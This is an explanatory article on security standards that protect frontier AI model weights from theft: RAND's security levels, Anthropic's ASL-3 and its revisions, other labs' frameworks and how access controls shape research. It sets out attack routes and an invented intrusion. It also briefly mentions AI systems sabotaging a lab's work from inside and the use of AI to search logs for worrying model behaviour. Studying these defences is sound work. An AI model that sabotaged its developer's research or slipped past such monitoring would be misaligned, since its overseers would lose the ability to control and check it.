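# Security standards for frontier AI labs against non-state attackers, and their effect on research work

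## What is being protected, and from whom

Security standards for frontier AI labs are written rules for protecting the most capable AI models from theft. Labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each hold a few very large files, called model weights, that cost enormous sums to produce. The standards describe who might try to steal these files and how difficult the lab should make it. Much of their vocabulary comes from the American research institute RAND and from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out a scale of attackers and defences. Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 Security Standard (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) and first applied it in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, without having established that the model required it.

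These security rules affect ordinary research, including how a researcher logs in, which programs run on a work laptop, who approves a change to the code and how fast data may leave the company's systems. Anthropic has published the most detail about them, so much of what outsiders know comes from the company's description of its own practices.

### What a thief gets

A trained language model is a very long list of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well, and the finished list, stored in files that run to terabytes, is the model's weights. The weights are the product of everything the developer spent on computing power, data and improvements to the method. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Rebuilding the weights from scratch means paying those costs again.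 A thief who copies the files needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), and the thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) compares the theft of a weight file with the theft of a research idea. Someone who steals the weight file can run the model and retrain it at once, without doing any research. Using a stolen training method takes computers, data and engineers, though a thief without them could still sell it. The weight file is therefore more useful to a criminal gang.

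Paying customers exchange text with a model but don't receive its weights. The model runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can monitor traffic, block answers and close accounts. Anthropic closed accounts after it found people using Claude in ways that could help with biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A thief who steals the weights can run the model on other hardware, beyond the developer's control, and alter it until it stops refusing requests. The nearest comparison is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such a model are "effectively meaningless".

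Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) ties this concern specifically to biological and chemical weapons. Most of the ways a model could help someone build such a weapon involve long, repeated exchanges, and someone with a stolen copy could have as many of those as they liked. A developer also cannot take back a leaked model. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked, and cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

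Researchers need more direct access to the weights than customers do. Training and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) both change the weights. Someone studying how a model arrives at an answer needs the intermediate numbers of the calculation, which a public API (the interface through which outside programs send requests to a model) does not normally provide. But RAND argues that most work with weights does not require general permission to read them, and that a narrow software interface can let people use a model while making the files hard to copy.

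Experts disagree about how many people should have access to a lab's weights. Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, some insisted that no lab can secure its weights without aggressively cutting the number of authorised people, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND thinks better interfaces would make the question much less contentious.

### Five attackers, five levels of defence

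RAND classifies attack operations rather than organisations. It ranks each operation by how many people work on it, for how long, with how much money and with what initial access, so a capable hacking group's untargeted attacks rank lower than an operation in which it spends months on one victim. RAND defines five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, and five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level is the security a system needs against the attacker with the same number. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the attacker definitions in full.

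| Attacker | Size of a single operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insider threats |
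| OC4: leading cyber-capable institutions, standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5: the top institutions, top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, with infrastructure built up over decades | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

RAND's scale is precise about attackers but vague about defences, because it attaches no probability to "likely". Two honest assessors could therefore disagree about whether a given lab has reached a level. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises the missing probability. In 2024, RAND considered SL5, the highest level, unattainable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) treats it as an option for 2028 or 2029, provided that work starts now.

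SL3 is meant to protect against criminals, corporate spies and disgruntled employees. It assumes an attacker with a hundred times the budget assumed at SL2, and it is the first level to include insiders. RAND leaves insiders out of SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. It groups them with crime syndicates because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. RAND's list of suggested measures for SL3 therefore includes both sets, on top of everything in SL1 and SL2.

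A lab that followed the benchmark would keep the weights in centrally managed, restricted storage and let people work with them only through copy-resistant interfaces. It would require more than one person to authorise sensitive access, run a programme to detect insider threats, and hire an elite outside team to attack its systems with access to the design and code. It would also maintain two independent layers of security, on the assumption that some attacker will have unexpected access or knowledge. Its attention to suppliers would, according to RAND, extend to those that provide its air conditioners. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but some wanted slightly more in SL3 and others slightly less. RAND offers the list as advice to security teams and doesn't claim that it is a compliance regime.

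### Who counts as an attacker under ASL-3

Anthropic's ASL-3 Security Standard, as set out in May 2025, covers attacks by hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause), criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations and corporate espionage teams. It also covers basic insiders, meaning Anthropic employees who have no access to the systems that process model weights. State-sponsored programmes are included only if they use broad, untargeted techniques.

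Anthropic's security standard excludes state programmes that single out the company, whether they use a novel chain of exploits or compromise someone inside it. It also excludes insiders whom a state has compromised, and sophisticated insiders, who have access to the weight systems or can request it. Finally, it excludes roughly ten non-state groups, which Anthropic does not name, that have the resources or backing of a state and can build new attacks out of zero-days (software flaws that the maker does not yet know about).

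"Non-state" is an approximate label. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers government hackers who attack many organizations broadly, but excludes private groups with government-grade tools and a lone researcher with weight access and a grudge. Whether an attacker is in scope depends more on skill, targeting and access than on employer. ASL-3 is also less demanding than RAND's SL3 on insiders. RAND's OC3 attacker category includes people as well placed as a senior member of the research team, so a lab could meet ASL-3 but fall short of SL3 because it isn't protected against such an insider.

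Anthropic excludes the targeted state programmes and the ten groups because it expects further testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they can already do. That reasoning is fair if the thief keeps the model, but a thief who sells it or posts it online could pass it to the attackers the standard was meant to stop. Lost productivity and convenience seem a better reason for the exclusion, since RAND expects defence against state operations to require significantly greater sacrifices of both than the levels below.

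### Six routes to the weights

Anthropic considered six routes of attack. An intruder has to get in, perhaps through an employee's device, a supplier, a building or a cloud service, then gain wider permissions and carry the data out.

Attackers start with employee devices. They send a file containing malware, trick someone into giving up a password (phishing) or steal a laptop. A small lapse can be enough. RAND notes that the breach of LastPass, a password-manager company, began through a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, for which a patch had been available for more than two years.

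An attacker who goes through suppliers tampers with something the lab will install or rely on, such as a software library, a development tool or the cloud provider's own systems. The lab then brings in the malicious code itself. Physical entry means breaking into an office to steal a device or plant a surveillance implant, and Anthropic also includes coercion of employees in this category. The equipment can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device.

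Intruders can attack cloud systems through internet-facing servers, the APIs behind internal tools, and misconfigured resources. Outside organisations that test models have such systems too. In March 2026, attackers stole an API key from one of them, METR, through a researcher's publicly reachable cloud machine on which a bug had disabled the login check. They used about $600,000 of model credits in three weeks, according to SC Media's *METR discloses 2 security incidents, including $600,000 model credit theft* (2026). The key gave them access only to a public model, but in May attackers probed METR's public systems in a sustained attempt to reach frontier models.

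In privilege escalation, an intruder with one employee's ordinary permissions looks for a way to gain broader ones that give access to something valuable. Exfiltration, the last step, is taking the files out over the network, through a compromised device or through an outside service. The size of the files hinders the thief only if defenders slow the traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a scheme for moving from SL3 to SL4 that would increase the time needed for covert copying from minutes or hours to days or years.

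RAND's longer catalogue lists 38 attack routes, eight of which RAND judges feasible only for OC4 or OC5 attackers. The catalogue also includes attacks that involve no break-in, such as model distillation, in which the attacker trains an imitation on the model's answers.

### An invented intrusion

Suppose a criminal group targets a researcher at a lab. The group has ten skilled members and several months to work, which places it clearly in the OC3 category. This scenario is hypothetical, but Anthropic has described every control in it.

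The researcher receives an email about a conference talk, follows a link to what looks like the company's login page and types in a password. The group can't log in with the password alone, because the login also requires a hardware security key, a small physical device that the researcher still has. The group then sends an attachment meant to install a program that gives it control of the laptop. Binary allowlisting blocks the program, because the laptop runs only software the company has approved. Anthropic claims only that allowlisting and its monitoring software stop less sophisticated malware. If the group instead exploits a flaw in an approved program, it can take control of the laptop.

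From there the group can read the researcher's messages, documents and code. It cannot read the weights, because the lab gives each role only the access it needs and divides the network into segments. To reach them, the group has to search for a way to gain more access, and risks being detected. The lab has planted honeypots, decoys that no employee has a reason to open, and unusual activity sets off automatic alerts.

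The group next requests access to the weights in the researcher's name. Under two-party authorization, a second person must see a justification and approve the request at the time, and the permission expires after a limited period. That colleague may well call the researcher to ask what the access is for. After being refused, the group tries to slip a change into the code that governs access, which is subject to change management. A designated team owns sensitive code, some changes need additional reviews, and every change must carry a cryptographic signature.

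If a tired reviewer lets it through and the group reaches a machine that can read the weights, the group still has to move terabytes out of the lab's network. The last barrier is an egress limit, which slows the copying. The security team can also detect the unusual traffic and cut the connection. In May 2025, Anthropic called its own egress limits preliminary and expected them to become tight enough only over time.

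The criminal group would have had an easier path to the weights if it had compromised the laptop of someone with standing access to them. It would also have looked just like a sophisticated insider. ASL-3 covers criminal groups but not sophisticated insiders, though a security team would find the two hard to tell apart. RAND observes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who masquerade as them.

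## What the written standards require

Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 Security Standard as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document setting out what the company will do before it trains or releases more dangerous models. It first applied the standard under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy and given the standard a looser status, but version 2.2 is still the fullest statement of what ASL-3 security means.

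The policy pairs dangerous abilities, which Anthropic calls capability thresholds, with the protection each requires. Two thresholds required ASL-3 security. A model reaches CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It reaches AI R&D-4 when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Two higher thresholds were CBRN-4, substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme, and AI R&D-5, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic expected these to require at least ASL-4 security, which would protect against state-level thieves, but it had not yet specified what ASL-4 would include.

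Anthropic had to show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. It therefore applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without having found that the model could help a novice build a weapon.

### Four things to show

To meet the standard, Anthropic had to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy doesn't give a probability for "highly" or a number for "most", so the phrase is imprecise in the same way as RAND's "likely". The policy gives more detail in four criteria, which mostly describe results and leave the choice of equipment open. Anthropic adopted this approach in October 2024, when it replaced more prescriptive safeguards with outcomes it would have to argue it had met, because it wanted to be able to change its methods as it learned more.

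The security team must first write a threat model that sets out who might attack, what they would want and how they would get to it, and show that it captures the risks to the weights. Anthropic suggests using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real intruders have used. For the criminal group in the invented intrusion, the threat model would trace the attack from phishing a researcher to making a false request for weight access to slowly copying the weights over the network, and the team would need a control for each step. The team must also say how it will revise the threat model as threats change.

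Most of the text concerns security frameworks. In five areas, Anthropic had to align its controls with industry standards and go further where the risks required it. The policy describes these areas in general terms, but in October 2024 Anthropic had also published a list of planned controls under 17 headings. Together, the two documents give a fair idea of what the company intended.

| Area | What Anthropic expected it to include | An example from the 2024 plan |
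|---|---|---|
| Perimeters and access controls | Physical security, encryption, cloud security, and less access to weights | Temporary access to weights, after a hardware-key prompt, a justification and a colleague's approval |
| Lifecycle security | A software inventory, supply-chain checks, binary allowlisting, careful hardware purchasing | Work computers that come directly from vetted manufacturers |
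| Monitoring | Patching, log management, product testing, traps for intruders | Fake model weights, planted to reveal anyone who opens them |
| Resourcing | Enough staff for security work | An in-house team with expertise in insider risk and incident response |
| Existing guidance | RAND's 2024 report, government advice, general standards such as NIST SP 800-53 | An executive risk council that follows the ISO 27001 standard |

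Anthropic called the 2024 plan non-binding, and in the policy itself it wrote only that it "expects" these measures to be part of meeting the requirement. The policy requires Anthropic to protect the weights, so a security team could drop one of the listed controls and still comply if it could argue that the rest were enough. Some important controls are also missing from the written requirement. For example, the egress limits Anthropic described in May 2025, which cap outgoing traffic, appear in neither the criteria nor the 2024 plan.

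The audit criterion is weaker than its name suggests. Read literally, it requires Anthropic to develop plans for auditing the security programme and sharing the findings with management. The company expected those plans to include independent checks of the threat model, tests of whether a sample of controls works in practice, and periodic attacks by outside experts recognised in hacking competitions. That would be a serious programme, but the findings go to Anthropic's own managers, and the criterion sets no passing score.

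The remaining criterion covers third-party environments, the computers of partners who run Anthropic's models. Anthropic had to document how every relevant model would still meet the other criteria there, since partners may have different safeguards. The policy covers this in one sentence, although weights stolen from a partner's data centre are as useful to a thief as weights stolen from Anthropic's own.

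### Anthropic marks its own work

The company itself decides whether it complies. Under version 2.2, Anthropic compiles a Safeguards Report, in which it documents the controls, argues that they satisfy the criteria and recommends what to do next. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then make the final decision. Before going ahead, they share the decision and the report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. The board doesn't vote on the report. Anthropic has to repeat the approval at least once a year.

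Outsiders have a limited role. Anthropic said it would generally ask outside experts for feedback, and would "likely" do so before a high-stakes decision. About once a year it would commission a third party to review only whether it had followed its own procedures. The reviewer could object that Anthropic had skipped the Safeguards Report, but not that the report had reached the wrong answer. The public and staff each get a summary. Staff can also report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic has promised that no non-disparagement agreement will stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

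The written penalties for falling short were severe. If Anthropic could not meet the standard immediately, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights in a single-purpose isolated network. If that failed, it would delete the weights. It would also stop training any model of comparable or greater ability until the security was in place. Such promises give a company a strong reason to do the security work early, but also a reason to interpret the standard leniently. The two people who applied the penalties also judged the evidence.

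Anthropic also allowed itself to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its reasoning was that it would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government for regulation. This provision was a footnote in 2025, but by 2026 the same reasoning was central to the policy.

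### The insider footnote

Under version 2.2, ASL-3 requires Anthropic to keep the weights safe from only some of its staff. The main text lists "internal employees" among the attackers covered, but a footnote narrows this considerably.

The earlier edition, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), took effect on 31 March 2025. In a footnote, Anthropic promised robust controls against most insider risk, except from highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Six weeks later, it replaced this with a promise to address only basic insiders. The new promise excluded sophisticated insiders, who have or can request access to the systems that handle model weights, and anyone compromised by a state, whatever their access.

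"Sophisticated" is an odd word here because the definition doesn't mention skill. It classifies insiders by their access to model weights, so a careless intern with access counts as a sophisticated insider, while a skilled hacker in the finance department counts as a basic one.

| Employee who tries to steal the weights | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter with a grudge and no access to weight systems | In scope | In scope |
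| A researcher with a grudge and persistent access | In scope | Out of scope |
| An engineer, bribed by a competitor, who can request temporary access | In scope | Out of scope |
| An office manager, without weight access, whom a foreign state has recruited | In scope, unless highly sophisticated | Out of scope |

How much this matters depends on how many people fall into the middle two rows. The policy doesn't give a number or define "systems that process model weights". Anthropic's 2024 plan was to replace persistent, high-privilege access with temporary access that people request when they need it. That is good security practice, but under the new definition everyone who may request access counts as a sophisticated insider. Those who haven't yet requested it also fit the definition of a basic insider, because they have no access today, so the two definitions conflict.

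Anthropic called the change "a minor revision" on its policy page. On 22 May 2025, eight days after the change took effect, the company announced that it was applying ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it, and he doubted that the revision was minor. If a large share of the technical staff can reach weight systems, the new footnote excludes a large share of the threat from the standard. It may also weaken the defence against outsiders, who can take over a researcher's account.

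Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold in the policy's change log. It argued that the danger at CBRN-3 comes from large numbers of people gaining access to a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards across the board) is more likely to cause that than a theft, and the relatively few employees capable of stealing the weights hardly change the risk. At AI R&D-4, the company was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging its work from the inside, which doesn't generally depend on anyone stealing weights.

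The first reason is partly reasonable, since a jailbreak needs no access to a secure system and can spread in an afternoon. But like Anthropic's case for excluding targeted state attacks, this reason assumes that the thief doesn't pass the weights on.

The second reason is harder to accept. If theft hardly mattered at AI R&D-4, it is not clear why the same policy required a standard against weight theft at that threshold. Greenblatt argued, more convincingly, that the revised standard may suit the weapons threshold but is too weak for the one on automated research. A model that can do a junior researcher's job would be valuable to a less careful or hostile developer, which could use it to speed up its own research. ASL-3 security also had to suffice for every model between AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5, from those that can replace a junior employee to those just short of dramatically accelerating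 the whole field.

A separate complaint is that Anthropic revised the test eight days before the announcement. Its rules allowed the board to approve such changes, and it published the change with a comparison against the previous text. The public record does not establish that the company would have failed the older test, but the timing of the revision made it impossible for outsiders to find out. The policy loses some of its value as a result, because its purpose is to bind the company in advance.

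### RAND's SL3

Anthropic's policy treats RAND's third security level only as guidance. The company committed to align with RAND's 2024 report "where appropriate", and it can decide when alignment is appropriate.

Anthropic states a security outcome and argues that it has achieved it. RAND's 2024 benchmark instead lists measures, such as copy-resistant interfaces and two independent layers of defence, and an assessor can check most of them by inspection. The benchmark is also meant to stop insiders with significant access, such as the researcher with a grudge in the table above.

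The 2024 list was so short that security teams could agree with it and still build quite different systems. In August 2026 RAND published a much fuller specification of SL3, with 262 controls against 31 attack routes. RAND adapted the controls from NIST SP 800-53, the American standards institute's catalogue of security and privacy controls for federal computer systems.

That catalogue is a sensible starting point, because many auditors and security engineers already know it. NIST sorts its controls into 20 families, and several of the measures that affect researchers have an ancestor there:

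- The access control family includes dual authorization, the general form of two-party authorization.
- Configuration management includes binary allowlisting under another name.
- System and communications protection covers the boundary of a network, including measures to prevent exfiltration. Egress limits belong here.
- Personnel security includes the screening of staff before they receive access.
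- Supply chain risk management deals with the companies and components on which a system depends.

NIST wrote these general versions for government systems of every kind. A lab has to adapt them to protect a file of several terabytes that hundreds of processes may need to read, while researchers change the surrounding code every day. Breaking SL3 into controls makes disagreements smaller and easier to locate, though someone still has to judge whether each control works. Two assessors who disagree about dual authorization, for example, can watch somebody request access, whereas they could only trade opinions about whether a lab is "highly protected".

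RAND has no power to make a lab adopt any of this. Its levels matter because other people's documents refer to them.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on RAND most directly. Its September 2025 version recommends a RAND level for each dangerous ability: security in line with SL2 for a model that could help low-resourced people build weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for one that substantially accelerates AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate a research team's work. The recommendation for the weapons threshold is therefore below the level Anthropic set for itself, while the one for automated research is stricter than ASL-3. This ordering is consistent with Greenblatt's criticism, because a model that can do AI research is worth stealing for more reasons, and to more capable thieves, than one that can help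 an amateur build a weapon.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs security controls suited to that level. OpenAI gives examples under headings similar to Anthropic's: threat modelling, layered defence, access management, secure development and supply chains, operational security, and independent audits. Unlike Anthropic and RAND, OpenAI doesn't provide a graded list of attackers, so it is hard to tell how capable an attacker the High standard should withstand. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

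Unlike all of these, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is backed by a law. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure, and following the Code is a voluntary way to show that they have done so. A company that signs must define a security goal that states which attackers its measures should stop, and these must include outside non-state attackers and insiders. An appendix lists measures such as a register of every stored copy of the weights, limits on the output of interfaces to the model, background checks and independent security reviews. Signatories may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. A developer that refuses to sign has the same legal duty and must show by other means that it complies.

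| Standard | Attackers covered | Assets covered | How specific | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3, policy version 2.2 | Most non-state attackers and basic insiders | Model weights | Four criteria, with expected measures | None; the company judges itself |
| RAND SL3 | Crime syndicates, and insiders with significant access | Model weights | 262 controls in the 2026 report | None; advice |
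| OpenAI, April 2025 | No graded list | Models of High capability or above | Illustrative list of controls | None; the company judges itself |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Those of the RAND level it recommends | Model weights | A RAND level for each ability | None; the company judges itself |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Outside non-state attackers and insiders, at a minimum | Unreleased weights and the systems around them | Objectives and listed measures, with substitutes allowed | Voluntary, but supports a binding duty |

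The voluntary frameworks have some indirect legal weight. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, such frameworks have served as a foundation for regulation, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Under its current policy, Anthropic addresses legal duties, such as those under SB 53, in separate compliance documents.

### What became of ASL-3

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that contained the ASL-3 criteria. GovAI describes the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The new edition withdrew that unconditional promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, explains that if one developer stops to improve its safety while others continue with weak protections, the least careful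 companies set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to doing the latter unilaterally.

ASL-3 remains in the first list. For models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. The policy describes the security protections only as "a number of noteworthy security controls". Anthropic may change the details if the measures remain at least as robust, and it will report updates. The policy no longer includes the four criteria. It also omits the definitions of basic and sophisticated insiders, except for a summary of the 2025 revision in the change log. An appendix explains that Anthropic still uses the ASL labels for existing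 protections but has found fixed lists of controls too rigid for planning future ones.

Anthropic says it will not go below the ASL-3 standard, but the only full description of that standard is in a policy that no longer applies. If the company dropped a control, an outsider would have to work out from the 2025 documents whether it had been part of ASL-3, and then take Anthropic's word that whatever replaced it was as good.

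Under the industry recommendation for the same weapons threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including by stealing weights. But Anthropic suggests a milder security measure, namely precautions against "opportunistic theft" such as central control of outside applications and software updates. Version 2.2 used the word "opportunistic" to describe the attackers that ASL-2 was supposed to stop.

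At higher thresholds, Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter than its own plans. For models that could stand in for the scarce experts needed to design novel chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic thinks the industry would probably need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. The company itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses.

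Another threshold, automated research, is met if either Anthropic's models could replace its entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or AI is plausibly driving a doubling in the pace of AI progress that looks likely to speed up further. The company again recommends roughly SL4, and adds that even malicious employees with the highest access should gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe. The controls would have to restrain everyone up to the chief executive. This recommendation covers the sophisticated insiders whom Anthropic excluded in May 2025, but the company cannot promise to follow it alone.

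Anthropic's promises for automated research are more limited but still substantial. It will complete ambitious security research projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search those logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or models. Searching for such behaviour by models reflects a change in the purpose of weight security. The 2025 standard concerned human thieves, but in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic includes model weight security in its account of how it guards against misaligned models inside the company.

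Anthropic now relies on disclosure for much of what the Safeguards Report used to do. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report that describes its protections and notes where practice has departed from earlier descriptions. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final judgement, but the board and the trust must also approve if the argument for going ahead relies heavily on risks that other developers already pose. A full outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information, though the trust can also ask for one.

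*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic says it has determined that this threshold is met. The company based this on the future models it expects and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In a system card dated 9 November for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic says it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it calls the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

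Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required at least ASL-4 security for models at the AI R&D-5 threshold, the nearest equivalent to the threshold in version 3.4, and Anthropic could not have gone ahead without it. Version 3.4 recommends the corresponding security level, roughly SL4, but makes it a condition for going ahead only in special cases. For example, it is a condition if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and then only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

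Anthropic has nevertheless moved toward isolation, though in May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had built prototype environments for working under extreme security and planned to run models in isolated environments soon. The following month it postponed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* also reports that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more research into similar environments. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic was acting to meet a higher standard. In 2026 the company's leadership mostly decides when to wait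 for better security, whereas in 2025 its policy specified when it had to.

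## Who may use the weights and who may see the research

Anthropic's policy left its security team to work out how researchers get to use a model's weights. The team's method, which the company described in 2024 and again in 2025, is fairly strict. Controlling what researchers know about each other's work is a separate problem, and RAND published a framework for it in 2026. A lab that followed this framework would have to change its habits much more, because researchers remember ideas and talk to one another.

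### One request, step by step

In an invented example, an Anthropic researcher who works on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model while it produces an answer, wants to know why a new model makes up legal citations. To find out, she has to load the weights on a machine where her own code can record the numbers passing from one layer of the model to the next. The steps are Anthropic's, though its two accounts of them leave out how long a permission lasts and who may approve one.

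She first logs in with a physical security key, which stops a thief who has only her password. The key helps much less if the thief controls her laptop, since malicious software can wait until she has logged in and then act in her name. According to Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company assumes that a compromised employee device is its highest-risk route of attack, so the later steps have to guard against a thief the system can't tell apart from her.

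Next she writes a justification. This alone stops almost nobody, because a thief can write a plausible one too. But it gives the approver something to check, and if the weights later turn up on the internet, investigators can compare what she said she was doing with what she did.

A second person then has to approve the request when she makes it. Anthropic claims only that this makes the compromise of any one account less likely to expose the weights, which seems right. Someone who controls only her account cannot get access, and neither can the researcher herself if she has a grudge and no accomplice. A careful approver would ask whether the citation project exists and needs this particular model.

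The system then gives the researcher only the permissions her project needs. She might be able to load one model on one research cluster, but not open other models or move the file. This limits what a thief gains by hijacking her session. But the project still needs her code to run beside the weights, and code that can calculate with the weights can usually read them.

Finally, the permission expires automatically. Expiry works well against patient attackers, because someone who takes over her account next month won't have access. It also removes access that people forget they have after changing teams. It is weaker against a thief who is prepared to copy the file immediately. Suppose the file is two terabytes and the permission lasts eight hours. Copying all of it in that time takes about 70 megabytes a second, which a one-gigabit office connection can carry, so another control has to slow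 the copying down.

The arrangement also makes monitoring easier. If few people have standing access, the security team has few open permissions to watch and can raise an alarm whenever the weights are read without one.

### Accomplices and careless approvers

The second-person rule cannot stop two employees who agree to steal the weights, because they can approve each other's requests. A colleague who clicks "approve" without reading is nearly as useful to a thief as an accomplice. Carelessness is probably a bigger worry than collusion, as a rough calculation shows.

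Suppose 100 people can both request and approve access, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a thief in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 9.5%. The chance that at least two do, so that one could approve the other's request, is just under 0.5%. If approvers grant one request in five without checking it, a lone thief who tries once succeeds in about 1.9% of years, roughly four times the chance that there are two thieves. On these numbers, carelessness is a larger risk than collusion as long as approvers grant more than about one request in twenty without checking.

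The same calculation supports shortening the list of authorised people. Cutting the list from 100 people to 20 reduces the chance of at least one thief by a factor of five, to about 2%, and the chance of at least two by a factor of about 25, to about 0.02%. The inputs are guesses, and assuming independence is optimistic, because thieves recruit friends and a hacker inside one laptop can use it to attack the next.

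A thief can also get past a careful approver. Even if the researcher makes an honest request and her colleague checks it properly, malware on her laptop can use the permission while it is active. The system still helps somewhat, because the thief has to wait until she needs access and then work within her time limit.

The rule also covers only people. Servers that process customers' queries read the weights all day without an access request, so an attacker who takes over one doesn't need to file a request either. The lab has to stop that attacker with its controls on code changes and outgoing traffic.

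ASL-3 doesn't require Anthropic to stop thieves who are allowed to request access to the weights, though two-party authorization will stop some of them anyway. A researcher who has a real project but plans to steal the weights will still pass every step, which helps explain why Anthropic was reluctant to promise more.

### Which research needs the weights

RAND (2024) argued that most work can run through a controlled interface, a service that runs the model on the lab's own servers, accepts a limited set of commands and returns only the results. If so, requests like hers should be fairly rare. Outsiders already use such interfaces. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it gave third parties access to its most capable models through an API to keep control of the weights, and that only Microsoft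 had received the weights outside the company.

A lab's own researchers need more access to the model than customers do, and how much more depends on the research they are doing. The division below is rough, because a lab can build an interface that allows more or less access.

| Research | What it needs | What a controlled interface can offer | What the researcher gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing what a model can do or will refuse | Questions and answers | Nearly everything | Little |
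| Fine-tuning | New weights made from the old ones | A service that takes data and settings, trains the model and files the result in the central store | Freedom to change the training method or take the result elsewhere |
| Interpretability | The intermediate numbers, and sometimes the weights | Recordings from chosen layers, or a place to run reviewed code | Quick exploration with methods that the service doesn't support |
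| Performance work | The model's structure and its behaviour on real chips | Dummy weights of the same size, for timing | Freedom to experiment on the real files |

Performance engineers make a model run faster or on fewer chips. They can do much of their timing with random numbers arranged like the real weights, because these mostly take as long to multiply. They need the real weights when they store the weights at lower precision to save memory, because they have to check whether the model's answers get worse.

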